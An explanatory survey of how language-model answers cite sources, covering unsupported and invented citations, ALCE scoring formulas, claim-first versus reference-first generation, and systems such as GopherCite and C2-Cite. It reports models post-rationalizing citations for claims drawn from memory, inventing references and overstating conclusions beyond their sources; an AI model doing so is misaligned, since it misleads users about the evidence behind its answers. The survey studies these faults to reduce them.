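# Generating references before or after claims in language model answers

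## What an unsupported statement is and how it is measured

Many chatbots now answer questions by searching for sources and citing them. A chatbot can write a statement and then cite a source for it, or select a passage from a source first and write the statement from that. Researchers have built both kinds of system, largely to reduce a common error in which the cited text does not support the statement.

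The error comes from how chatbots generate text. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then selects one and adds it to the text. The model learns these probabilities by training on a very large body of text, and developers can shift them afterwards by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. This process does not check facts or citations. *GhostCite* (2026) points out that academic references follow such rigid templates that a model can easily produce a convincing one for a paper that doesn't exist.

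*Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024) describes retrieval-augmented generation in three steps. First, a search component called the retriever finds a handful of documents for the question. The program then joins the question and the documents into one prompt, the text that the model will continue. Finally, the model writes its answer token by token. The retrieved passages make some continuations more likely, but what the model learned in training still affects the output.

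Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that standard retrieval-augmented generation has no built-in way of pointing back to its documents, so developers have to add one. The simplest way is to number the passages and instruct the model to put the right number after each sentence. Some developers also train the model to cite; 45% of the papers in the survey involved some training.

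A claim is a sentence or clause of the answer that asserts something checkable. Its reference is the source text offered as evidence, which can be anything from one sentence to a whole passage. A claim is supported if it follows from its reference.

### Four different faults

People use "hallucination" for at least four different faults, and a method that cures one of them may do nothing for the others.

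The most familiar kind of unsupported statement is a claim that its own reference does not support. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, gives an example. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

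When a cited page does not support a claim, another page in the search results may still support it. A claim that no retrieved passage supports is a different fault, because choosing a better citation cannot repair it. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates the two faults with a pair of grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the system lists. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. In the paper's example, three of seven citations point to a source that does not support the statement. Two of the three belong to a statement that no listed source supports. The third belongs to a statement that another listed source does support, so the evidence was available but the citation pointed to the wrong source.

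*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) shows how much the distinction matters. It tested whether models can back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. The quotations that Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported 37.1% of its claims. When another model searched the sections Claude had read for the missing evidence, the figure rose to 85.1%, so most of the apparent failures came from not attaching the right text.

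A claim can also be supported by its source and still be false. The appendix to *Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from the training data for ReClaim, a system that alternates between quoting a source and writing a claim from the quotation. The question is why a dryer sheet helps with a shirt full of static. One of the retrieved web pages states that the sheets carry a fabric softener full of "positively charged electrons", which bond to the negatively charged ones. The answer in the training data quotes this passage and then repeats it as a claim. The attribution is correct, but the claim is false because electrons carry negative charge, so the example teaches a model to repeat a source's errors. No method that only ties claims more tightly to sources will catch such an error. Somebody has to judge the source itself, which is why *When fluency outpaces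 provenance*, an article on health misinformation, lists the adequacy of a source as a separate question from whether it exists and whether it supports the claim.

Finally, a citation can point to text that does not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. They counted an address as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Between 3% and 13% of addresses met that test, depending on the system. The count excludes links to real pages that have since gone offline. It also excludes made-up quotations attributed to real pages.

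Most of the ten systems date from 2024 and 2025, and the problem looks smaller now. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, applied similar categories to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that 1–2% of citations were invented. A real source is no guarantee of support, though. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on open biomedical questions, nearly all the cited papers existed, but only 37.4% of them fully supported the claim they accompanied. (The automatic judges read only titles and abstracts, so the true figure may be higher.)

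### Scoring an answer

The standard scores come from ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. ALCE computes them with TRUE, an entailment model that takes two texts and outputs 1 if the second follows from the first and 0 if it does not. TRUE agreed with human judges on about 85% of support decisions, so its outputs can be wrong.

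Write φ(X, s) for the classifier's output on source text X and sentence s, and let C be all the passages that s cites, joined together. Then:

support(s) = 1 if s cites at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

support score = sum of support(s) over all sentences ÷ number of sentences

Papers call this citation recall, AutoAIS or, in the case of ReClaim, the correct attribution score (CAS). An answer could push it up by citing everything in sight, so a second score looks at each citation separately. A cited passage c is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone and the sentence does not need it:

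c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

citation precision = relevant citations attached to supported sentences ÷ all citations

A hypothetical answer to the ALCE question "When did the US break away from England?" has three sentences and cites five passages, A to E.

| Sentence | Cites | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress voted for independence on July 2, 1776. | A | Yes | A |
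| Britain recognized it in the Treaty of Paris, signed on September 3, 1783. | B, C, D | Yes | C, D |
| Most Londoners welcomed the treaty. | E | No | None |

Suppose passage C gives the date of the treaty, D gives its terms, and B describes the diplomats' lodgings. The second sentence needs both C and D for full support, so both citations count. Removing B does not affect that support, so B is irrelevant. Passage E mentions the treaty but not what Londoners thought of it, so it does not support the claim about their views. Two of the three sentences are supported, so the support score is 67%. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 60%.

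Under this rule, two passages that each support a sentence alone both count, because Gao and colleagues did not want to penalize a writer for citing a second source on an important point. But a passage that supports only half of a sentence scores zero if another passage supports all of it.

ReClaim's version of precision, the citation redundancy score (CRS), applies to single sentences, whereas ALCE's applies to passages. It removes the sentences of a reference one by one and checks whether the claim still follows from the rest. The dryer-sheet reference has three sentences. The claim follows without the first, which only describes dryer sheets as the best-known way to prevent static, so the reference should score two out of three. The same claim should get full marks on the support score, even though it wrongly describes electrons as positively charged.

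Neither score measures how good the answer is. A system can get near-perfect citation scores by copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing it. ALCE therefore measures answer correctness separately, by checking how much of a reference answer the output contains. For questions with short answers, this is the fraction of the listed answers that appear word for word in the output. Stolfo, who uses the same measure, gives an example with three listed answers: Pacific Ocean, Gulf of California and Sea of Cortez. An output that mentions only the first two gets a score of 2/3. For open-ended questions, a language model reduces the reference answer to three short claims, and the entailment model checks how many of them follow from the output.

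### The test questions

Two of ALCE's three question sets recur throughout research on the order of writing. (The third, QAMPARI, asks for lists of names.)

ASQA consists of ambiguous factual questions, so a full answer has to cover several readings. The question about the US and England is typical, since both 1776 and 1783 are defensible answers. The evidence comes from Wikipedia, split into 100-word passages.

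ELI5 takes its questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They are mostly how and why questions, such as how student loans affect getting a mortgage, and the evidence comes from a web crawl of 899 million passages. Correctness scores on ELI5 are low for every system. In 2023, ChatGPT was given five passages per question, and its answers contained only 12% of the short claims used to score them. An open question has many good answers and the three claims for each question capture only one of them, so this score does not mean that 88% of what ChatGPT wrote was wrong.

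*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is a separate, harder collection of 2,177 questions from people with formal training and at least three years' work experience in one of 32 fields. The questions come from their professional lives and include why gallic acid has an affinity with trivalent iron ions and whether a court can ever consider illegally obtained evidence. The same experts then judged several systems' answers to their own questions, rating separately whether the evidence supported each claim, whether the claim was correct and whether the source was reliable. In medicine, about 35% of claims lacked complete support, and about 51% had evidence from sources that the experts did not consider reliable.

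### How common unsupported claims are

Amani and colleagues published the broadest recent measurement in September 2026. They collected conversations donated by 613 users and put 1,000 prompts to models from the same four companies, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They split the answers that used web search into small claims and checked each claim against the pages the system had found. Only 30–46% of claims were supported by the citation right beside them. Other citations in the same answer supported a further share. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims were supported only by search results that the answer never cited. That left upwards of 15–20% with no support in anything retrieved.

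The unsupported claims were also less accurate. ChatGPT's averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation. The measured share of unsupported claims may be somewhat too high, because a claim can look unsupported when the checker fails to extract the relevant text from a page. Even so, the gap between what the models found and what they cited is large.

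Older figures are worse, though the tests differ too much to compare directly. Stolfo ran the open model Pythia 12B on ASQA and counted a sentence as grounded if it followed from either a retrieved passage or one of the five closest documents in the model's training data. Even by that generous definition, about 56% of sentences were ungrounded. Larger models did better, but with Falcon 180B, the largest in the study, roughly a quarter of the output that contained correct answers was still ungrounded. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported.

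Long research reports do no better than chat answers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked, but the cited page supported the facts in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. Their program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may be sentences without their own citation.

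Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found an even wider spread in August 2025. The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. Their automatic judge matched human raters only moderately well, so the exact numbers should be given little weight, but the judge's errors are unlikely to explain such a wide spread.

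The newest models also draw conclusions that their sources support in part but that are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. A yes-or-no score handles this problem badly. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) graded the main conclusions of reports from seven systems on a five-point scale. They found that outright invention was rare, but that every system overstated at least 22% of its conclusions to a degree they consider misleading. The share was about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research.

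## Why the order of writing could matter

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and a search returns three passages:

- A: "Jack Lang opened the bridge on 19 March 1932."
- B: "The two halves of the arch met in August 1930."
- C: "Grace Cossington Smith painted the unfinished bridge in 1930."

The chatbot could produce the same two-sentence answer in any of four ways.

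| Arrangement | What the system writes, in order |
|---|---|
| Claim-first | The bridge opened in March 1932 (A). The halves of its arch had met in August 1930 (B). |
| Quote-first | "Jack Lang opened the bridge on 19 March 1932" (A). "The two halves of the arch met in August 1930" (B). The bridge opened in March 1932. The halves of its arch had met in August 1930. |
| Interleaved | "Jack Lang opened the bridge on 19 March 1932" (A). The bridge opened in March 1932. "The two halves of the arch met in August 1930" (B). The halves of its arch had met in August 1930. |
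| Post-hoc | The bridge opened in March 1932. The halves of its arch had met in August 1930. Then, in a separate step: A for the first sentence, B for the second. |

In claim-first generation, the model writes each claim and then its citation, all in a single pass. In quote-first generation, it selects all the quotations before it writes any of the answer. In interleaved generation, which ReClaim uses, it alternates between writing a reference and writing the claim based on it. Quote-first and interleaved generation are both reference-first, since each claim comes after its evidence.

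Post-hoc citation attaches sources to a finished answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of it. In one, the model answers from memory and the system then searches for supporting sources. In the other, the model reads retrieved passages before it answers, but the system chooses the citations in a separate step.

The usual argument for putting the reference first is that a model that writes the claim first can rely on memory. It may have learned in training that the bridge opened in 1932, so it can write that date and then cite whichever passage looks closest. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It might then cite a page that says so, or a page about Berlin's nightlife that only contains the word "Berlin".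 The first citation would pass any check of whether the page supports the claim, even though the page had no influence on the answer.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory when they are given passages to use. They replaced a fact in the passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If a model still gave the original date, it must have come from memory. Across six small open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. The rate depended on the size of the change, falling from 13.3% to 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model when the false date was 2–5 years off instead of 18–40. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, even though the edited passages no longer contained the claimed value.

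Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia, near the top of that range. Wallat and colleagues found a much higher share, up to 57%.

Writing the reference first doesn't by itself guarantee that the evidence shaped the claim, because a model with a date in memory can use that date to select a quotation.

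### Why order should make no difference

Probability theory gives a more general reason for doubt. Let P(claim) be the probability that the model writes a particular claim, and P(reference | claim) the probability that it then cites a particular reference. Both depend on the question and the retrieved passages, which stay the same throughout. By the chain rule of probability:

P(reference, claim) = P(claim) × P(reference | claim) = P(reference) × P(claim | reference)

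The left side is the probability of generating that reference and that claim together. Claim-first generation computes it using the middle expression, and reference-first generation uses the expression on the right.

Here is an invented set of probabilities for the bridge question.

| Passage cited | Opening date claimed | Probability | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1932 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 1930 | 0.25 | No |
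| C | 1930 | 0.35 | No |

Suppose the model samples freely, choosing each option at random in proportion to its probability. If it writes the claim first, it writes 1930 60% of the time and then cites C in 0.35 ÷ 0.60, or about 58%, of those cases, so the pair (C, 1930) appears 35% of the time. If it picks the reference first, it picks C 35% of the time and always follows it with 1930. Each of the other pairs is also equally likely in both orders, so the answer is supported 40% of the time either way.

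Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove the general result for token sequences of any length and any fixed reordering, so moving all the quotations to the front makes no difference either. If reference-first systems do produce better-supported answers, this argument must fail for some reason, and there are three main candidates.

### Inconsistent probabilities

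The chain rule applies only if both orders share the same joint probabilities, and a model's training doesn't guarantee that. A model might write 1932 with probability 0.40 when the claim comes first, but select passage A with probability 0.70 when the reference comes first and then always write 1932. The probability of 1932 would then be at least 0.70 in one order and 0.40 in the other, which is inconsistent, and this model would give more supported answers if it selected the reference first.

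Real models are inconsistent in this way. In *CONTESTS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) took pairs of neighboring words and computed the probability of each pair in both orders. Every model they examined gave inconsistent results. Larger models were more inconsistent among autoregressive models, the kind behind most chatbots, but more consistent among models built to fill in blanks.

Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, tested LLaDA-2.1-mini, a model that can fill in the words of a text in different orders. Yao kept 1,000 texts fixed and changed only the order in which the model scored their tokens. The average log probability per token ranged from −3.00 for left-to-right order to −3.49 for an artificial order that next scored whichever token the model was least confident about. On average, each token was about 1.6 times as probable in left-to-right order as in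 the artificial order, which makes a whole text of 128 tokens about 10²⁷ times as probable.

Neither study tested the order of quotations and claims, where the effect may well be smaller. Luo and colleagues trained separate GPT-2 models on the same neuroscience papers with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. The forward and backward models predicted text almost equally well, while the scrambled ones did much worse. Swapping the order of a claim and its quotation is a far milder change than scrambling the words, because both sentences stay readable.

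Newer models may also be more consistent when they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to state probabilities and update them on new evidence. The models generally violated Bayes' rule, which follows from the chain rule, but did much better with reasoning and the ability to run code. However, the probabilities that the models wrote down may differ from the ones that determine the next token.

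### Taking the likeliest option

Order can matter even for a perfectly consistent model, because many programs don't simply sample from the model's probabilities. With greedy decoding, the program picks the most likely token at every step. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that this may not produce the most likely sequence overall.

In the bridge example, a greedy claim-first model chooses between 1930, with a total probability of 0.60, and 1932, with 0.40. It picks 1930 and then cites C, the more likely of the two passages that go with that date, but the claim is unsupported. A greedy reference-first model chooses among A at 0.40, C at 0.35 and B at 0.25. It picks A and then writes 1932, which is supported. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but the claim-first model picks the wrong date because that date's probability is the sum of the probabilities for B and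 C, whereas the reference-first model compares each passage separately.

The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Suppose two passages, A and D, both support 1932, and the probabilities are 0.30 for (A, 1932), 0.30 for (D, 1932) and 0.40 for (B, 1930). The claim-first model picks 1932 and cites a passage that supports it, while the reference-first model picks B and writes the wrong date. This case is not unusual, because search results often include several pages that state the same correct fact.

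Most chatbots use something between free sampling and greedy decoding, controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples freely, and lower values shift probability towards the more likely options. At 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the date and the passage letter each take one step, the first example then gives a supported answer 46% of the time with the reference first and 31% with the claim first. Karan and Du (2025) prove the underlying point in *Reasoning with Sampling*, that lowering the temperature at each step is not equivalent to favoring the most likely whole sequences.

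An experiment in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) loosely fits this account. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro assigned labels to documents, for example whether an abstract supports a scientific claim, and quoted their evidence either before or after giving the label. Quoting first lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 4 to 5 percentage points on four of the five datasets and raised it slightly on the other. The order made no significant difference for Gemini, which sampled more freely, at a temperature of 1.0 compared with 0.7 for GPT-4. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the study measured whether the labels were right rather than whether the quotations supported them.

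Some models are much more sensitive to order. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), three models made choices in an experiment on affordable housing. When Gemma 3 12B wrote an explanation before choosing, 35% of its choices differed from those it made with no explanation, all in the same direction, compared with 1.4% when it chose first. A consistent model that samples freely would choose each option as often in one order as in the other, so a shift like this suggests that the model's probabilities are inconsistent or that it takes likelier options too often, but the experiment doesn't show which.

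### Hiding the other passages

Once a reference exists, a program can change what the model sees before it writes the claim. The most important such change is restricted context, which hides the full passages so that the model works from the selected reference.

One version of ReClaim uses two models. The first reads all the passages and selects a reference. The second writes the next claim using only that reference and the earlier references and claims. Xia and colleagues reasoned that the second model doesn't need the full passages because the selected text already contains the information for the claim. This version had higher support scores than their single-model version, which also had the full passages when writing claims.

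The chain-rule argument doesn't cover this setup, because it assumes that the model sees the same passages throughout. Suppose the model has selected passage B, about the arch. If it can still see A, it may take the bridge's opening date, March 1932, from A and leave B as the citation. If the program hides A, the model is less likely to write anything that B doesn't support, though it could still produce the date from training.

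A program can restrict the claim writer to a reference only if the model selects that reference first. Other safeguards work in either order. GopherCite, the system that Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, writes the claim first and still forces every quotation to match the source word for word. This order lets its developers score an answer without its evidence.

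Writing the claim first allows other repairs, such as replacing or removing a bad citation, but these mostly leave the claim itself unchanged. The system in *MegaMem* (2026) finishes its answer and then keeps only the documents that directly support it. This filtering cut the average number of listed documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without changing the quality of the answers.

### When the reference is a bad choice

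When the reference comes first, a poor reference limits the claim that can follow. If the model selects passage C and the claim writer has only that passage to work from, the writer can state that an artist painted the unfinished bridge in 1930. That claim would be scored as fully supported, but it wouldn't answer the question. Worse, the writer may mistake 1930 for the year the bridge opened.

Elbakian and Carton's results suggest that this risk is real. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, GPT-4's quotations matched the evidence human annotators had marked with 84% precision when its label was right and 12% when it was wrong. Across most of the datasets, wrong labels came with misleading quotations more often than with missing evidence. These results don't establish that the bad quotations caused the wrong labels, since a model already likely to choose the wrong label may also be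 more likely to quote text that supports it.

Better evidence did help. When the researchers added the annotators' evidence to the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on SciFact rose from 83% to 95%. It was still 91% when the prompt included that evidence without the rest of the document. On MultiRC, whose questions depend on several sentences of a paragraph, removing the rest of the document lowered accuracy from 89% to 83%, so even evidence selected by people can leave out context that the model needs.

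A claim can also need support from more than one passage. For example, neither A nor B alone supports the statement that the bridge opened 19 months after the halves of its arch met. A reference-first model has to select both passages for a comparison it has not yet written.

### What experiments can test

If inconsistent probabilities are the main cause, changing the order should change the share of supported claims even when the model samples freely and sees the same passages. Either order could do better, and the better order could differ from model to model.

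An effect that comes from choosing the most likely option should disappear at a temperature of 1 and generally grow as the temperature falls. It should favor putting the reference first when several passages suggest the same wrong answer, and the claim first when several support the right one.

If hiding the other passages is what matters, changing the order alone should have little effect. Support should rise when the program hides those passages, even if the selected reference stays the same. Answer correctness should then depend heavily on the quality of the references, so replacing the model's selections with better ones should improve it. An experiment can separate these explanations only by changing the order, the temperature and the visible text one at a time.

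## Writing the claim first and its citation second

The simplest claim-first systems need only numbered passages and an instruction to cite them, with no extra training. Gao and colleagues used this method as the baseline for ALCE, and researchers still compared new systems with it in 2026.

### A number after each sentence

ALCE's prompt begins with an instruction to answer using only the search results, some of which may be irrelevant. Every sentence of the answer must cite one to three results, and no more than it needs. Two worked examples follow, then the search results as numbered passages (usually five), and then the question.

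All the passages are in the model's context while it writes, so any of them can influence a sentence, but the model cites a source only after completing the sentence. If no passage supports the sentence, the model can't go back and change it.

A sample output in the ALCE paper shows how this goes wrong. The question is why raw cookie dough carries a salmonella risk when a packaged product called Cookie Dough Bites is fine. The answer ends by claiming that the product is safe because it contains pasteurized egg and heat-treated flour, citing two passages. One reports a government warning about raw flour, and the other is by a parent who bakes at home with pasteurized eggs. None of the five passages mentions Cookie Dough Bites or heat-treated flour, and one that the sentence doesn't cite even links packaged cookie dough to an E. coli outbreak. According to the reference answer, the product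 is safe because it contains no eggs.

The wording of the prompt makes a modest difference. With ChatGPT on ASQA in 2023, a one-sentence instruction gave a support score of 69.6%, compared with 73.6% for the full instruction. Removing both worked examples lowered the score to 69.3%, but one example worked as well as two.

The choice of model matters far more. The original LLaMA 13B had a support score of 10.6%, whereas Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 51.1%. Gao and colleagues observed that the original LLaMA models could copy facts from the passages but often cited the wrong passage or none. Their low support scores may therefore be due more to wrong or missing citations than to errors in the claims.

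Support also improved when the researchers sampled four answers and kept the one with the highest support score. ChatGPT's average score rose from 73.6% to 84.8% on ASQA and from 51.1% to 69.3% on ELI5. Some of that gain is an artifact of using the same entailment model to choose the answers and to score them. Human judges who rated a sample of the answers found smaller gains of about 5 and 9 percentage points.

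Another variant resembles quoting first. ChatGPT extracted a useful snippet from each passage before the answer began, so the prompt contained ten snippets instead of five full passages. The support score on ASQA fell to 65.3%, although correctness rose slightly. This result counts only weakly against selecting evidence first, because the variant changed both the number of sources and the form of the text.

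### A quotation after the claim

GopherCite gives the reader a quotation to check. Menick and colleagues built it at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from a model called Gopher with 280 billion parameters. It writes each answer in a fixed template:

`%<Claim>%(Document title)%[Quote from document]%`

An answer to the bridge question would look like this:

`%<In March 1932.>%(Sydney Harbour Bridge)%[Jack Lang opened the bridge on 19 March 1932.]%`

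The symbols let a program separate the claim from the quotation and detect when the model is quoting, so that it can force an exact match with the source. If c stands for the documents in the prompt, the order of the template corresponds to:

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

With the claim first, the chain rule splits the joint probability into the probability of the claim and the probability of the evidence given the claim. This order lets Menick and colleagues score an answer without its evidence. They can also supply their own claim and have the model continue with a quotation, so the same model can be used to find evidence.

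Both are conveniences for the developer. The researchers do not argue that this order produces better-supported claims, and their ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a system) vary the training, the number of candidate answers and the model size, but not the order. They also acknowledge that they do not try to ensure that the quotation is the reason the model made the claim. The training rewards a claim and a quotation that agree, which allows post-rationalization.

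Sometimes the quotation doesn't support the claim. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in a poem called "9-3", GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lines from the poem that contain no date. Raters marked this answer as plausible but unsupported.

GopherCite also limits the model's context. It sends the question to Google Search, then cycles through the documents, giving the model one document per answer, until it has more answers than documents. A second model picks the best answer. Because the model has only one document at a time, it can't take a fact from one and cite another, a mistake that remains possible with ALCE's prompt. This milder form of restricted context works even though the claim comes first, because the program chooses the document before the model writes anything.

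### Training GopherCite on human ratings

No good training set of claims with quotations existed, so Menick and colleagues made their own. They showed Gopher a few handwritten examples and had it generate tens of thousands of candidate answers. Paid raters judged whether each answer was a reasonable reply to the question ("plausible") and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 answers that passed both tests.

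They then trained a smaller model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. It was trained on 33,242 comparisons, of which 5,817 came from an existing fact-checking dataset rather than from ratings of Gopher's answers. Like the raters, the reward model is given the quotation but not the rest of the document, so it can fail to detect that a quotation is misleading out of context.

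In reinforcement learning, GopherCite generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts GopherCite to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. When GopherCite answers a real question, the reward model also selects among the candidate answers. The results below are the percentages of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

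| Version | Short factual questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| With reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

The paper's figures of 80% and 67% thus depend on generating many answers and discarding all but one. A single run produced a good answer at most 61% of the time on the factual questions and 46% on ELI5. For comparison, raters approved 83.5% of the answers and evidence that people had written or selected for the factual questions.

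The tests were small, with 115 factual questions and 121 from ELI5, and the margins of error are about 6 to 8 percentage points. The ELI5 questions were also easier than average, because the researchers kept only those whose top answer on Reddit contained a link.

GopherCite can also decline to answer when the reward model gives its best candidate a low score. When it declined about 30% of the questions, raters approved about 90% of its remaining answers to factual questions and 80% of those to ELI5 questions. Using the reward model's score to decide which questions to skip worked better than using the probability GopherCite assigned to its answer.

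The training mattered because Gopher was poor at choosing quotations at first. On ELI5, raters approved only 20.7% of its answers when it wrote its own quotations after seeing a few examples. They approved 42.1% when a program instead matched each finished answer to the sentences with the most similar wording, though the program also had eight candidates to choose from, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers used this two-step method for the first round of ELI5 training data, so a system that cites in a single run learned partly from citations added afterwards.

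On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers, because there may be no page contradicting the slogan that the model could quote.

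### How a request for citations changes the claims

ALCE and GopherCite do not show whether asking for citations improves the claims or only attaches sources to them. *Cite Before You Speak* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2025) tested this on an Amazon shopping assistant that answers questions from product information and customer reviews. One prompt gave the model instructions and examples for answering shoppers without mentioning citations, and another asked it to cite its sources. A separate model, Llama 3.1 70B, then split the answers into claims and checked whether any retrieved text supported each claim, regardless of what the answer cited.

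On real customers' questions, asking for citations raised the share of grounded claims from 83.86% to 95.46%. (The 13.83% improvement reported in the paper is the relative increase.) On artificial questions about the pros and cons of products, the share rose only from 96.52% to 98.65%. Most of the texts retrieved for the artificial questions were relevant, compared with 41.1% for the real ones, so asking for citations seems to help most when fewer of the retrieved texts are relevant.

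A further test supports that reading. It used 60 questions to which none of the retrieved texts was relevant, such as whether any reviewers had owned a product for over a year. With the citation prompt, all 60 answers indicated that the information was missing. With the other prompt, only 36.67% of the answers fully matched the product facts. The model may be more likely to say that information is missing when it has to cite a source. However, an assistant can also raise its share of grounded claims by making fewer claims, and the study did not measure whether the answers remained as useful.

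The citations were much worse than the claims. On real questions, only 52.48% of sentences had a citation, and 50.07% of those were perfectly cited, or roughly a quarter of all sentences. A sentence counts as perfectly cited only if every cited text supports the whole sentence on its own, so a sentence that combines two reviews would fail even if they fully supported it together. The study shows that asking for citations can improve the claims a great deal even when many of the citations are wrong.

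Despite its title, *Cite Before You Speak* does not compare citing before a claim with citing after it. Its baselines have no citations, and its own system probably puts them after the sentences they support. The paper doesn't include the prompt, but it describes appending citations to statements and generating both in one pass. Although a citation can't influence the sentence before it, the instruction to cite can, because the model reads that instruction before writing anything. Any study that compares a reference-first system with an ordinary chatbot therefore has to rule out that the difference came from the instruction to cite rather than from the order.

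The assistant used one prompt for several features, and adding citation instructions also made the other features, such as suggestions for related questions, worse. Zeng and colleagues fixed this by giving the model access to those instructions only when it was writing a cited answer.

### Giving the citation mark some content

Two training methods from 2026 still have the model write each claim and then its citation in a single run, but they change what the model learns about the citation marks. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a bracketed number carries little meaning for a model, because the same number can stand for a page about penguins in one prompt and a page about mortgages in the next.

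C2-Cite gives each mark some of its document's content. Language models represent every token internally as a list of numbers called an embedding. If a document has N tokens with embeddings e₁ to e_N, C2-Cite represents its citation mark by their average:

c = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) ÷ N

As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be ordinary text or a citation. For a citation, the model converts its current internal state into another list of numbers, z, and compares it with the average for every document:

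P(cite document i) = exp(cᵢ · z) ÷ sum of exp(cⱼ · z) over all documents j

The closer the match between z and a document's average, the more likely the model is to cite that document.

Each mark comes between its own sentence and the next. Training also pushes the model to pay attention to earlier marks as it continues, especially the most recent. The model therefore writes each claim before its reference, but with a summary of the previous reference available.

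Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B this way and then removed each part in turn. The table shows citation F1, which combines the support score and citation precision into one number that is high only when both are high.

| Version | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full C2-Cite | 75.3 | 54.8 | 29.6 |
| Without the training on attention to earlier marks | 70.4 | 50.8 | 18.6 |
| With ordinary embeddings for the marks | 48.8 | 38.5 | 26.1 |
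| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 47.1 | 25.8 | 25.6 |

On ASQA, the document-based embeddings account for nearly all of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. They also raised answer correctness from 40.9% to 48.8%, so they seem to have changed the claims themselves, rather than only helping the model choose the right passage for claims it would have written anyway.

Citation training can also make answers less correct, as the researchers found when they fine-tuned the model on the same data with and without citations. They suggest that citation marks disrupt patterns learned in the original training, but they didn't test this explanation.

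The ablations did not change the order, but Yu and colleagues' comparison with other systems includes "Attribute First, then Generate", which selects its source text before writing. Using the same Llama model, it had a citation F1 of 42.2 on ASQA and 9.8 on ELI5, compared with 57.9 and 34.3 for ALCE's simple claim-first prompt. It scored higher on QAMPARI, 18.7 to 14.3. Its lower scores on ASQA and ELI5 can't be attributed to the order alone, because it also splits the work into several steps, which may be too much for a small model without special training.

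### Pointing to the exact sentence

*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to add more detailed citations. After each factual sentence, the model writes a tag that identifies the document, the sentence within it and how the claim uses that sentence. The use can be quotation (the same or nearly the same wording), compression (a summary) or inference (a conclusion the source implies but doesn't state). A tag can list several source sentences. The model has all the documents in its context as it writes.

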